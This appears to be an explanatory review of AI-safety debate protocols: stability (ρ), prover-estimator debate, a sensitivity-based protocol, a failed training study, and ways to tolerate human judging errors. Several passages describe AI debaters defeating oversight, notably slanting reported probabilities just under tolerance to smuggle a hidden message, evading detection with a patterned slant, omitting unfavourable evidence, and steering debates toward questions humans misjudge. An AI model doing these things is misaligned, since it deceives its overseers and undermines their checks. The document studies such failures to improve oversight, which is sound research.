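An argument is stable if small errors in its sub-claims can change its conclusion only with small probability. More precisely, suppose that each sub-claim, taken alone, has at most a probability ε of getting the wrong answer. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every way the errors could be related:

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

The paper originally defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and corrected the definition to use the probability of each sub-claim on its own.

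Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would require reversing one sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, while the conclusion is certain to be wrong. So 1 = ρ × 1/4, which gives ρ = 4.

An argument that fails if any of its six steps is false is less stable. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is false, each step has a one-in-six chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ must be at least 6. It needn't be higher, because the chance that at least one step is wrong can't exceed the sum of the six separate chances. If each step has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could have up to a 30% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for the majority of studies. ρ rises to 100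 for an argument with 100 necessary steps, but stays at about 4 for a two-thirds majority, however many studies there are.

An argument is unstable when a large error in its conclusion can go unnoticed as small errors spread over many parts. A conclusion that depends entirely on one sub-claim has a ρ of only 1, because any error in the conclusion appears in full in that sub-claim. An argument can therefore be stable without much evidence behind its conclusion.

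### What the protocol guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. Completeness means that an honest prover does well if the argument is stable and the prover can answer every sub-claim. With d splits before the human's decision, such a prover can expect at least this much, whatever the estimator does:

expected reward ≥ 1 / ρ^(d+1)

The drug example shows why. Suppose there is one split, ρ is 4, and a human can judge any single study. The prover truthfully says that most studies support the drug. A dishonest estimator puts the probability at 20%, and the prover replies that this is too low.

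| What the estimator does | Initial reward for the prover | Reward after the split | Reward after the human's decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 100% throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| States 20%, then tells the truth about the studies | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| States 20%, then gives each favourable study 80% to match | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |

The estimator saves 0.05 at the start by lying but loses 0.2 later. Spreading the lie across more studies doesn't help. Because ρ is 4, the estimator must be wrong by at least 20 percentage points about some study to make the majority 80% likely to fail, and the prover can send that study to the human.

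Soundness limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For every prover strategy, there is an estimator who can hold the average reward to:

expected reward ≤ (share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η (eta) is a margin that the estimator can shrink by doing more computation. A prover who is right on only 70% of questions therefore earns less than one who is always right, provided η is small enough. This holds even for unstable or obfuscated arguments. Suppose one of a prover's ten sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero.

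Stability is therefore needed only for completeness. Without it, a true argument may lose, because the protocol can't distinguish it from a false one. Mathematical sub-claims often depend on every step, and the paper suggests that debaters could settle them with machine-checked proofs.

The guarantee has practical limits. With five splits and a ρ of 4, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/4,096. The margin η must be even smaller, and the estimator's computation grows with 1/η², which is therefore more than 16 million. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting the probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in a real debate. The result applies on average over many questions, when the estimator has adapted to a fixed prover strategy, so the estimator could still lose on a particular question.

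Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train a prover and an estimator on questions about long reading passages. They trained the estimator to minimise its Brier score, treating a stronger model's answers as correct. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward stayed near zero or below. In a sample debate, the sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each a probability close to 50%.

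Guan and Hou think the failure is structural, but the limitations they list weaken that conclusion. Their models were small (1 to 8 billion parameters), the debates were shallow, and they did not train the estimator with the protocol's own rewards. The study is evidence that training can fail before any deliberate obfuscation occurs, but it is weaker evidence that stronger models would fail too.

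### Winning by showing that an argument is too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea of stability but removes the probabilities. The first debater splits the claim and states whether each sub-claim is true or false. These answers must lead to the debater's conclusion under the agreed rule. The opponent then calculates ρ. If it exceeds a limit fixed in advance, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues until a human judges one small claim.

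Suppose a debater says that two thirds of the studies support the drug. If most of the studies don't, at least a quarter of those listed as favourable must be wrongly listed, so a random pick from that list has at least a 25% chance of exposing the lie. If the debater says that 50 of 99 studies are favourable, one wrongly listed study would reverse the conclusion. Here ρ is 50, and the opponent can win by pointing this out.

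With d levels of splitting, each run has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of exposing a false conclusion. For two levels and a limit of ρ = 4, that chance is 1 in 16, so 72 runs are enough to catch a false conclusion 99% of the time. If each claim split into 99 studies or findings, checking everything would require judging 9,801 small claims. But the method saves no work when every step of an argument must be true. Two levels of six steps contain only 36 final claims, and random checking would take 164 runs to reach the same 99%, which is more work than judging all 36.

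This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. An honest debater with a stable argument always wins, and the chance of catching a false answer holds for each question, not just on average. The opponent doesn't have to adapt to the first debater's strategy or know which sub-claim is false. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can query but not look inside. Any such protocol has to ask the human a number of questions that grows roughly in proportion to ρᵈ.

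The drawback is that every sub-claim must be true or false. Debaters would have to replace "The likelihood ratio is 20" with a claim such as "between 2.5% and 3.5% of honest payments come from a new device". This works for a frequency the bank can count, but it works badly for a one-off event, because people may have no better answer than a probability.

### Slanting numbers without losing

A penalty for wrong probabilities needs some tolerance, since honest estimates also contain errors. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* examines what a debater can do within that tolerance in the step-by-step protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), where the opponent can halt the debate to have one reported probability checked.

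In the paper's example, the official question is whether a bridge is unsafe, but one debater also wants to suggest that poor maintenance caused the damage. The debater shifts every reported probability slightly in a direction that depends on this second message. No single report is wrong enough to lose the debate, and the verdict hardly changes, but together the shifts reveal the message. The amount of information revealed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift's size, until the whole message has been conveyed.

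The safe slant is less than 0.04 percentage points per report in the least sensitive case the theorem covers. At that slant, the message would need about 6 million steps to come through clearly, so this is a risk for long computations, not for a 20-entry ledger. The tolerance in a ledger is much wider, and undetected exaggerations of 10% in all 20 entries would multiply the odds by 6.7.

The paper's remedy lets the opponent challenge a persistent slant as well as a single bad report. The verifier averages the signed errors over a window of recent reports. Random errors mostly cancel but a steady slant doesn't, so a window of 100 reports allows a threshold ten times smaller than the one for a single report. With this check, the honest debater in the theorem wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a slant large enough for the window to detect wins less than 1% of the time. A debater who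 slanted some reports up and others down in a prearranged pattern might still escape detection, since the guarantee covers only a constant slant.

Organisers could apply the same idea to ledgers. If honest errors are equally likely to favour either side, the chance that at least 16 of 20 errors favour the debater's own side is about 0.6%. But organisers need records to identify the errors, and a debater might slant only the entries that have no records.

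### The agreed rule for combining sub-claims

Prover-estimator debate and the sensitivity protocol both take the rule for combining sub-claims as given. Li and colleagues assume a simple rule that everyone accepts at the start and that gives the right answer whenever the sub-claims are answered correctly. People must be able to check that a proposed split into sub-claims meets this condition. In a debate about evidence, the rule itself includes most of the inputs the debaters dispute.

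Suppose the rule for the bank wrongly treats every payment that shows all three signs as fraudulent, and the records confirm that this payment shows them. An honest estimator who gives the right probability of fraud, 23%, then loses money, because the prover called 23% "too low" and the rule returns a yes. Training would push the estimator towards 100%.

A rule that multiplies likelihood ratios has the same weakness. If the sub-claims are that the separate ratios are 20, 5 and 3, a human may correctly confirm all three even when the device and the location are the same piece of evidence. The joint distribution doesn't fix this because it represents how errors in the sub-claims are related. Here the sub-claims are true, and the mistake is treating them as three separate pieces of evidence.

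The companion post to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on automating safety research, similarly argues that debate and related methods may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. The paper warns that AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones because the models share training data and weights. If ten copies of one model approve the same estimate, their approval may therefore be little more evidence than the approval of one.

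The sensitivity test can encourage debaters to leave out unfavourable evidence. A debater with 50 favourable studies and 49 unfavourable ones fails the test. If the debater omits 24 of the unfavourable studies, 50 of the remaining 75 are favourable, and ρ falls from 50 to about 4. The debater may still describe every listed study accurately, so the opponent needs a separate way to object that the list is incomplete, and the rule must specify which studies belong on it.

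A probability tree with a missing branch raises the same problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges that its protocol lacks both the argument and counterargument of ordinary debate and the Bayesian structure of some other proposals. Organisers could let the debaters argue about the rule first, but the debaters would then be arguing about reference classes and independence, and these protocols offer no new method for that.

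### Human judgement at the end

The other shared assumption is that people answer the final questions correctly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" as a condition separate from solving obfuscated arguments. If people consistently accept an inflated likelihood ratio or an attractive but misleading reference class, a prover can steer the debate to a question where they will make that mistake, and the estimator does best by predicting it.

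Successful experiments may understate this risk. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to tolerate some human errors without knowing where they are. Suppose people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions. The debater trying to refute the claim may replace the human's answers to any set of questions no larger than that share. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater can win only with an argument that survives any such replacement. An argument that rests on one doubtful answer would fail, while one with several separate lines of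 support might survive.

The list of replaceable questions could be too long to write down, so Irving borrows an idea from cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of the refuting debater before the debate and ask it, one question at a time, whether to replace the human's answer. They reset the copy after each question, and test it on a random sample of questions to make sure it doesn't replace too many answers. The copy would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, which Irving concedes could be very hard.

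A larger difficulty is deciding which questions the share refers to. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate into that 1%, for example by making it depend on whether a frequency is one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. Using the share for the questions that debates produce avoids this mismatch, but organisers then need to know how often people are wrong on those unusual questions.

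The allowance can also be too large. In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai points out that the questions relevant to one case may be a tiny fraction of all questions. If 0.5% of the questions are about payments abroad and the allowance is 1%, the refuting debater could replace every answer about payments abroad, and no argument that relied on those answers could win.

Dai also asks how to set ε by experiment without correct answers to compare with the human ones. In reply, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests checking some answers with larger teams of experts who have more time. Otherwise, Irving would raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it slightly. That would show how much error the debates can tolerate, but not how much there is.
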